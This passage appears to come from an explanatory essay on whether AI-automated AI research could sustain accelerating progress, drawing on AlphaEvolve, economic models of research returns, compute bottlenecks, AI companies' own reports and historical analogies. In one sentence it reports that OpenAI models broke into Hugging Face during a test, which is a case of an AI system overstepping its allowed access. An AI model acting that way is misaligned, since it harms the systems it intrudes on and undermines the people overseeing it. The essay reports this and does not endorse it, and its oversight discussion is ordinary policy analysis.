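2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program and its score in the database, and the loop begins again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this search to natural selection. The language model introduces variation, as mutations do, and the evaluator measures fitness. The model can make many mistakes without ruining the search, because bad programs get low scores.

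AlphaEvolve's results in mathematics are impressive, and anyone can check them. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best method since 1969 had needed 49. The team also tried it on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

The figures for AlphaEvolve's savings inside Google come from the company itself. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. AlphaEvolve also found a 23% speedup for one of the kernels (small, heavily used programs) used to train Gemini, the language model that AlphaEvolve itself relies on. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Optimizing such a kernel had taken engineers several months, and AlphaEvolve reduced this to days. Its first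 contribution to Google's AI chips was to remove some unnecessary bits from a circuit, but standard design software independently caught the same improvement.

AI did help to make its successors, but the effect was small. Judging by its figures, the kernel took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. At a 1% saving every three months, halving the training time would take about 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that algorithms double in efficiency every nine to sixteen months, mostly through human research. Novikov and his colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each round of feedback takes months.

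A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported much wider use. The company's engineers now regularly use the system to optimize the design of its next AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for deciding which data a computer should keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Google published these results while promoting a product and presumably left out the failures. If the results are broadly right, though, single gains can be far larger than 1%.

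During a run, AlphaEvolve improves the programs in its database, but its language model stays the same. Its discoveries contribute to a new model only when engineers use them in training one. Google Cloud tells customers that AlphaEvolve's cycle "repeats recursively", which makes it sound closer to an intelligence explosion than it is.

People also choose what to improve. Novikov told VentureBeat that his team tries to identify "critical pieces that can be accelerated". They then have to write an evaluator that rewards what they want, which can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and others working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Some work can't be evaluated automatically. Novikov and his colleagues call this their system's main limitation,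 citing natural sciences in which researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments.

Whether AlphaEvolve is narrow is also debatable. Its search procedure only improves code against a score, but the language models that propose the changes are among the most general systems available. Older evolutionary programs relied on handwritten mutation rules. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used small models trained only on code and needed millions of suggestions, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. The team also tested a version of AlphaEvolve with only a small language model, and it did worse. None of these comparisons isolates generality, since the systems differ in other ways and even the small model may have been fairly general, but they all suggest that the general component contributes much to AlphaEvolve's results.

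AlphaEvolve, a more general system, also outperformed AlphaTensor, which DeepMind had built specifically for matrix multiplication. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), AlphaTensor had improved on the known methods for 4 × 4 matrices only in binary arithmetic.

### Narrow parts and a general whole

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, has long argued that successes in narrow AI don't add up to general intelligence. A narrow system often works because its designers built their own understanding of the task into it, which doesn't carry over to the next task. He also thinks a general mind depends on close cooperation between its parts, such as memory helping when reasoning gets stuck. Engineers who develop the parts separately may therefore see little sign of general intelligence until nearly all the parts are in place.

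A defender of the narrow route can reply that the systems only need to produce better AI together, which doesn't require them to form a mind. This answers Goertzel as long as the work goes to plan. But suppose a new chip makes training slightly unstable, and weeks later a chatbot gives strange answers as a result. The systems that design chips and test chatbots each handle only their own task, so somebody has to suspect a connection that no system was built to look for.

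Drexler answers that coordination can be a service too, and that complicated services can be combinations of simpler ones. Companies do things that none of their employees could do alone, but their success is weak evidence about organisations made of narrow parts, because every employee is generally intelligent. A clerk with a narrow job can still notice that an order makes no sense and ask about it.

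Evolution is better evidence, because it produced human intelligence through mutation and selection, neither of which is generally intelligent. A simple process can evidently produce general intelligence if it searches for long enough. However, evolution took billions of years, and a singularity is supposed to be fast.

The essayist known as Gwern raised a different objection in 2016, arguing that AI agents will outcompete AI tools. A tool waits for a person to act on its answer, while an agent acts by itself. In share trading, for instance, a firm whose program has to wait for approval will lose to one whose program doesn't. Gwern also argued that agents will learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. If he is right, developers who want the most capable AI will build agents even when they intended to build only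 tools.

The market has mostly developed as Gwern predicted. AI companies now sell agents that write and run code for hours, so Drexler was wrong to expect weak incentives to build general agents. As he expected, though, today's agents generally have a task and a client, and using them doesn't change the underlying model, which the developers improve separately. But he was too hopeful that a bounded task would keep a system's behaviour within bounds, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while taking part in a test.

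Agency and generality are separate properties, though people often treat them as one. A thermostat is a very simple agent with one skill, and a language model that only answers questions is a fairly general tool. RAND, an American research institute, has modelled the economic effects of a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where AI can do tasks at least as well as people and copy itself. The Agent World represents the arrival of general AI. These are useful extremes, but systems can fall between them. The narrow route could avoid Gwern's objection by using narrow agents.

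The success of general models makes the argument for narrow systems harder to defend. When Drexler wrote in 2019, it was reasonable to expect a separate system for each task. Companies now use the same language model to translate, summarize, write code and answer customers. They pay to train it once, and what it learns from one kind of text helps with others. Some specialized systems, such as AlphaFold and the best chess programs, still do better at their tasks, and small models can be much cheaper to run. But a common arrangement today is a general model that calls on narrow tools when it needs them. The coordinator, which proponents hoped could be simple software, is then the most general part of the system.

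### The work that people keep

Suppose the narrow systems are excellent at everything except a few jobs that people have to keep. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole project. He used it for computer programs in which only some of the work can run faster. If people keep a share h of the original work, and machines do the rest s times faster, then

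speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If machines take over 90 days of work in a 100-day project and do it 50 times faster, they finish their share in 1.8 days. People still need 10 days for the remaining tasks, so the project takes 11.8 days, about 8.5 times faster than before. If the machines worked instantly, the project would still take 10 days, the same tenfold limit as in Thorstad's example of a computer program.

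| Share of work people keep | Speed-up if the rest runs 50 times faster | Limit with infinitely fast machines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 33.6 | 100 |
| None | 50 | no limit |

The law also shows why the feedback weakens. In the 100-day project, the human tasks now take up about 85% of the time. If better AI doubles the machines' speed again, the whole project gets only about 8% faster. Each generation of AI therefore speeds up work on the next by less, even if it is twice as fast as the one before.

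The law assumes that the tasks happen one after another and that the project stays the same. Real laboratories can get around this to some extent by hiring more people for the slow tasks, letting machines test thousands of ideas while the staff do something else, or moving towards research that needs fewer human decisions. The limit of 10 is therefore only a rough guide to how much progress could speed up, but the laboratory can't exceed it just by buying faster machines.

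An 8.5-fold speed-up would still give AI research more than eight years of progress, at the old rate, in each calendar year. But the new rate would then stay constant unless people's share of the work kept falling. For research to go 1,000 times faster, that share would have to be below 0.1%, or less than 2.4 hours of the original 100 days.

Narrow systems could plausibly take over much of the work that can be scored automatically, such as speeding up code, laying out chips and searching for mathematical constructions. Those gains could be worth billions and shorten the time between generations of AI. The remaining jobs would include choosing which problems matter, writing the evaluators and noticing when a high score means that the evaluator is wrong. These jobs differ from one project to the next, so it is hard to train a specialist system for them in advance. Language models can already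 help with them because they are general. If language models eventually take over the last few per cent of the work, the laboratory might look just as Drexler described, with many separate services and no single machine in charge, but the explosion would still depend on general AI.

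## Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Even if machines took over all AI research, progress would keep speeding up only if research effort grew faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists have tried to estimate both, and AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI already does, but neither kind of evidence is very solid yet.

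### More effort against harder ideas

The standard model of research comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, who later co-wrote the work on weak links. Applied to AI software, it is:

dA/dt = c·E^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing to train an equally capable model.
- E is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ is the gain from more effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make improvements twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work.
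- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.
- c is a constant that sets the units.

If research effort is constant, efficiency grows exponentially when β is 0 and rises by the same amount every year when β is 1. In the second case, if the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four, so a company could keep the doubling time steady only by hiring more and more researchers.

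AI changes this because more efficient software is also a source of research effort. When A doubles, the same chips can run roughly twice as many AI researchers. If E grows in proportion to A, the model becomes

dA/dt = c·A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth is now hyperbolic if λ exceeds β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. In the model, β already represents Thorstad's objection that good ideas get harder to find. The objection rules out acceleration only if β is at least λ.

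Small differences matter a lot. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months and β is 1:

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

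Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If λ is 1.2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years, but no laboratory could achieve this because training and testing a model takes time.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1, but the ratio alone does not determine how quickly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns are also 1.2, but the first three doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months.

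The ratio is useful because researchers can estimate it from past research done by people. If effort and efficiency both grew exponentially, the returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency tripled every year while effort doubled, the returns were about 1.6.

### Estimates from past software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made such estimates for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They found returns of about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good public records of its development, and about 1.4 for computer vision. If each field had to rely on its own gains, chess research would therefore slow down, while computer vision research would speed up.

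These figures have wide margins of error. There is no direct record of how much useful thinking went into a field, so researchers use rough substitutes, such as the number of people publishing in it. Computing power also grew throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better machines for experiments.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought used similar evidence in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They adjusted their estimate upwards because efficiency figures miss some of the ways models improve, and downwards because a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could run only a limited number of experiments. Their final range was 0.4 to 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2.

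They then ran a simulation many times, drawing the returns and other uncertain numbers from ranges they considered plausible. Once AI can fully replace human AI researchers, they think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of it will. The simulation is a good way to work out what their assumptions imply, but the probabilities are reliable only if the ranges are, and the ranges are largely judgement. The critical value of 1 lies well inside their range for the returns, so the historical evidence does not settle whether progress would accelerate at all.

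### Chips for experiments

AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. The simple model leaves this out by treating twice as many AI researchers as twice as much research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training runs of its models. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that never directly became part of a product. If a company doubled its automated researchers without buying more chips, the researchers might spend much of their time waiting for results.

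How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They checked how the companies' mix of researchers and chips changed as the relative prices of the two changed. If companies buy many more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes.

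Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two models. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which means that abundant AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. Their second model measured computing by how many experiments it could support at the scale of the best current AI models. It gave an elasticity close to zero, which means that extra researchers would be almost useless without extra chips. With only four companies and about a decade of data, Whitfill and Wu could not tell which model was right.

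The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. Researchers can learn a lot from a few chips if techniques that work on small models also work on large ones. If they have to test techniques at full scale, each experiment needs more computing as the models grow. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. A company whose own training runs and chips grew at those rates could run fewer full-scale experiments each year than the year before.

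One study found that algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. This suggests that some apparent software progress depends on having more chips. If so, software progress would slow when the supply of chips stopped growing, even with unlimited AI researchers.

AI companies could do much to resolve this. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and seeing how much each team achieves. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. The managers' guesses would not be conclusive, but they would be better evidence than outsiders have now.

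### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors also avoid the question of exactly how researchers and chips combine. They look at how much more research a company does when its AI improves by a given amount. They ask whether this is enough for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds people or chips. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time.

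They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three numbers:

returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is above 1. The estimate uses 1 for the returns to research, because both software efficiency and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year. Epoch's data suggest that the index rises by about 6.5 points when training computing grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The estimate also relies on the assumption that better software has the same effect, so doubling software efficiency would add about 4.5 points.

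Each additional point has to add at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They estimate that the real figure has been about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its programming assistant. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

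On these figures, the feedback loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain acceleration. Each time software efficiency doubles, the better AI increases research effort by just under 50%, but research effort would have to double.

This calculation is useful, but changing a single input can reverse its result. Cunningham and his co-authors take their figure for software progress from a 2024 study of how models learn from text. A 2026 estimate that includes every stage of development puts the improvement at tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still tripled, the returns to research are about 2.1 and each index point needs to add only about 7%, so the 9% would be enough.

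However, 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to human labour, and they cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% a point. The loop would then be too weak even with the faster estimate of software progress.

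Another estimate of the missing number comes from older research on how much extra computing can make up for a weaker model. This research implies that one index point is worth about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. But more AI researchers add to total effort only in proportion to their share of the research budget. To reach the 15% threshold, running them would have to take up at least half of that budget if a point is worth 30% more researchers, and practically all of it if a point is worth 15% more. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share.

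But it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. Such rapid growth is a good reason not to treat 9% as a constant. Cunningham and his co-authors also expect the number to rise, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

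### Spurts and wider loops

A feedback loop that is strong enough now could weaken later. Amdahl's law applies to computing costs too, so the processes that AI can't improve would eventually limit the gains from the ones it can. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and his co-authors therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the processes that AI is bad at improving limit it.

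They expect the biggest gains in work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in the basic design of models. AlphaEvolve's successes fit this expectation quite well. The need for better data could also limit progress. Some researchers think that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. AI can help to filter text or create practice problems, but filtering the same text probably gives a large benefit only once.

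Acceleration could also be confined to a narrow range of skills, such as optimizing AI software, which would be an example of Chalmers's correlation obstacle. AI laboratories would then have a real feedback loop, but it would have little effect on the rest of the economy.

More capable AI brings in more revenue, which companies spend on chips and data that could improve AI further. This financial loop adds to the research loop, so the two can sustain acceleration together even if each is too weak alone. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, as the 9% estimate implies, the financial loop would have to supply the other 0.44 to reach the required total of 1. It would also be slower, since a chip factory takes years to build.

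Anthropic is one example of this. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times what it was a year earlier. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. But it made an operating loss that quarter, partly because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Having more money therefore does not immediately get a company as many chips as it wants. Investors, who have paid for much of the industry's growth so far, could also stop funding it.

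### What the companies report about themselves

AI companies have the best evidence on how much AI contributes to their research, but they have reasons to slant it. Anthropic, which has published the most, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

However, people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and none of it is fully autonomous. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, which may have biased the ratings. More importantly, the share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster research goes. By Amdahl's law, if that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. Claude presumably speeds up some of the other 74% too, but the index does not measure by how much.

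Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to Fortune (2026), the essay said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Claude's share had passed 90% by September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the daily average for 2024.

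If the two measures are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold within a few months. Nothing else about Anthropic's progress seems to have changed nearly as much, so the volume of code is a poor guide to the pace of research. Because AI can write code with little effort from engineers, they may now ask for tests, tools and experiments that they would never have bothered to write themselves. AI may also write longer programs than a person would.

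A more relevant measure compares the decisions Anthropic's researchers made in their work with the ones Claude made. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Good judgement about what to try next is supposed to be one of the last things people contribute, so a steady rise would be important. But Anthropic compared its own models with its own staff, and making one good decision is easier than directing a project for months.

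In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The system is evidence that AI can take over a lot of research labour, but if people have to keep intervening, their time limits how many of these systems the company can use.

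### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The policy describes this as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the phrase refers to AI doubling the rate of progress. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model that September, found no sustained doubling.

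The company's tone changed six weeks later, when it filed an amended prospectus for its share sale on 2 November. Anthropic's *S-1/A-1* says that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, Rijo reports. The warning is based on internal estimates and on expectations about future models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic says that no existing model has met the threshold, though it is still evaluating the data.

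The Chinese report also mentions the objection that a prospectus is partly an advertisement. A company that wants investors to pay a high price has a motive to say its product is about to improve itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the first version in October and concluded that "closing the loop" on AI research was the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

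But companies can also get into serious legal trouble for misleading investors. This statement appears among the risks, where companies have a reason to list anything that might go wrong, and its cautious wording, "may imminently", commits Anthropic to almost nothing. The warning is therefore decent evidence that people inside the company take the possibility seriously, but weak evidence about when it will happen.

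In the same passage, Anthropic admits that it has failed to notice a large increase in the speed of its own research until after it had happened. It says this could happen again because the data it uses to measure the pace arrive late. Outsiders, who have less detailed records, could easily miss an acceleration too. The finding in the Opus 5.5 system card is therefore less reassuring than it first appears.

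Even if Anthropic crosses its threshold, that would not show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because a laboratory whose pace doubled once and then stayed at the new level would meet the definition. In the model of research, this happens if AI makes researchers much more productive but λ is no larger than β.

Infobae reports that Anthropic does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible, and that it is considering a policy change to keep people in charge. Such a rule could slow research a great deal. In Luuk's simulations, a highly intelligent researcher working on purely digital problems finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when a tenth of the steps also needed time-consuming authorization. The advantage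 shrinks because a faster researcher spends a larger share of its time waiting for permission. A company under pressure from rivals would have a strong incentive to speed up those checks or drop them.

### Tests by outsiders

METR, an independent group, has run the best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers. In early 2025 it had 16 experienced developers do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and it chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

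The tools in that trial are now badly out of date, so the result is little evidence about the models of late 2026. The developers' misjudgment of the tools' effect is still relevant, because much of the evidence from AI companies consists of people estimating their own productivity. If experienced programmers could get even the direction of the effect wrong, a reported fourfold gain could be wrong by a large factor.

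METR's attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools suggested that AI had begun to help. Developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many developers kept certain tasks out of the experiment because they were no longer willing to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers put their gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. This is lower than the figure from Anthropic's staff, but it has the same weakness of relying on workers' own estimates.

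All of this concerns programming, which is only one part of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues tested more of the process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have seen the answers in their training data. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

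Two case studies are too few to support a success rate, and both companies have since released better models. The people judging the machines had written the original papers, and may have judged them by how closely they followed their own approach. Still, the pattern matches other evidence. According to Cunningham and colleagues, safety reports show recent models beating people at optimization problems that the people had 8 to 40 hours to work on, but often failing at complex debugging. AI seems to have become very good at improving a score but is still much less reliable at working out why something went wrong.

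Autonomous systems often make quick gains on an optimization problem and then get stuck. Cunningham and a co-author compare this to picking apples. A new machine quickly strips the branches it can reach, and then progress depends on whether the next machine can reach higher. This matters for estimating the returns to research, because someone who measured only the first few weeks would greatly overestimate how long the gains could continue.

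### Looking for a bend in the curve

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, raises a simpler objection in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). If AI were already driving an explosion in AI research, the results should show it. He reads the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. Epoch's index also supports his objection, since it has risen at about the same rate since 2024, even though AI has taken over much of the coding in that time.

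Naam's objection is strong against anyone who says an explosion has begun. Staff and chip numbers have grown quickly since 2024, so the steady trend already includes much extra human effort and money, as well as whatever AI has contributed. If the loop were powerful, these together should have produced an obvious acceleration.

It is less decisive about the next few years. Agents that can do hours of research work are recent, and the benefit of a better research tool appears only when the models it helped to build come out. A feedback loop that is just becoming strong enough to sustain acceleration would also look like ordinary progress at first, as the table of doubling times shows. When λ is 1.2, the second doubling is only six or seven weeks shorter than the first, and no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect that difference reliably.

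A larger change would be easier to see. The figures that Cunningham and his co-authors use imply that a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency adds about 7 points a year to Epoch's index, roughly half of its recent growth of about 15. If AI doubled the pace of software progress and nothing else changed, the index should rise by about 22 points a year. That difference should be visible within a year or so, unless the models are learning things that the index does not test.

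Forecasters disagree about how likely this is. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing (chips and better software combined) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark, of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. He was predicting a different event, so the forecasts could all be reasonable. An AI system might build its successor without human help and still take as long as people do now.

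The same distinction applies to a paper published in September 2026 by more than twenty researchers, including Clark, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The paper is notable for bringing together senior people from rival companies and some of the industry's most prominent critics. The extrapolations concern the length of the projects AI can complete. If they are right, they give a rough date for when research effort will start to grow along with software efficiency, but λ could still turn out to be smaller than β.

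## Large change without a singularity

If λ turns out to be smaller than β, AI research will not keep accelerating by itself. AI could still change society as much as the steam engine did, because the Industrial Revolution happened without runaway growth. Britain's output per person grew by well under 1% a year in the first fifty years of the Industrial Revolution, but industrialization eventually changed almost every part of life.

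Transformative AI is usually defined as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed this definition in 2016. It depends only on AI's effects, so it could include a collection of narrow systems and would exclude a general AI that nobody used.

Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone thought people were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they distinguish three levels:

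| Level | What changes, practically for good | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity |
| Radically transformative AI | Society as a whole, on the largest historical scale | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's definition corresponds to the top level, although the middle level has the same name as his term. No level requires general AI, and nuclear weapons changed warfare permanently without any intelligence. The levels don't require runaway growth either, because a change can be irreversible without leading to faster and faster change.

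### What narrow systems have already changed

AlphaFold is the clearest example in science. Biologists had spent about half a century determining the structures of roughly 190,000 proteins by experiment, and a single structure could take years. In July 2022, DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million. The predictions vary in reliability, and researchers still run experiments to check the important ones, but they can now start with a good guess about almost any known protein.

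The best-known case in warfare is the Israeli army's reported use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. Six intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, which published their account in April 2024, that the system scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a target even though they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, a program with one narrow skill removed most of the human work that had limited the number of targets.

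Chinese police in Xinjiang used a program that combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to pick out people for investigation. According to government documents that journalists published in 2019, the program flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention. The program could have this effect even if it was inaccurate, because officials acted on its results either way.

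The case from public debate is Facebook's recommender system, which the company changed in 2018 to favour posts that would get people to comment and share. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021 include a complaint from a Polish political party, whose staff estimated that the change had shifted their posts from half negative to 80% negative. This is one party's account of its own behaviour, and it had a reason to blame Facebook. But the mechanism is plausible, since politicians want people to see their posts and so have reason to write what the software promotes.

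None of these systems could design a better version of itself. They had large effects because people connected them to laboratories, armies, police forces and a network with billions of users.

### Why electricity took forty years

Economists call a technology general-purpose if people use it across the whole economy, it keeps improving, and it leads to many further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and computers are another. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had been just as slow to raise productivity.

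The first public power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. The big rise in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that drove the machines through belts. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the shafts. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel but had few other benefits. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a cheaper single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this usually required a new factory, and owners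 had little reason to replace one that still worked.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson also described a measurement problem, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It buys new software, and ten workers spend a year redesigning the firm's procedures around it. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics ignore the value of the redesign. The following year everyone returns to normal work and output reaches 115. Productivity then appears to rise by 28%, although it is only 15% higher than before the firm bought the software. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

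"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, once hidden investment related to computers and software is counted. That is a lot of missing output, but it built up over decades, so it does not support the claim that cheap computing had already made the economy accelerate.

People can also use the J-curve as an excuse, because a technology that will eventually transform the economy looks much like an expensive failure in its early years. Anyone who uses the curve to explain disappointing figures should be able to point to the redesign that firms are paying for and say roughly when the gains will appear.

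Clark expects AI to change how often people invent general-purpose technologies. Even if he is right, organisations may still have to restructure to benefit from each one, as manufacturers did when they built single-storey factories to take advantage of electric power. Inventions could then arrive faster than organisations can use them, which is close to Vinge's picture of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs.

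### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI and that its effects will take decades to spread. They still consider it important, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, building useful applications, and adoption by people and organisations. Each stage has its own speed. A laboratory can train a much better model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it needs a reliable product, trained staff and clarity about who is responsible for its mistakes.

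One of their examples is a program from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for early warning. Developers could find these problems only by trying the program in hospitals, and they cannot safely rush such trials.

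A more recent case shows the gap between invention and application. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) describes a test on which GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, for less than $3 each on average. The physicists who wrote the test caution that success on assigned problems has not yet led to AI-led advances in the field.

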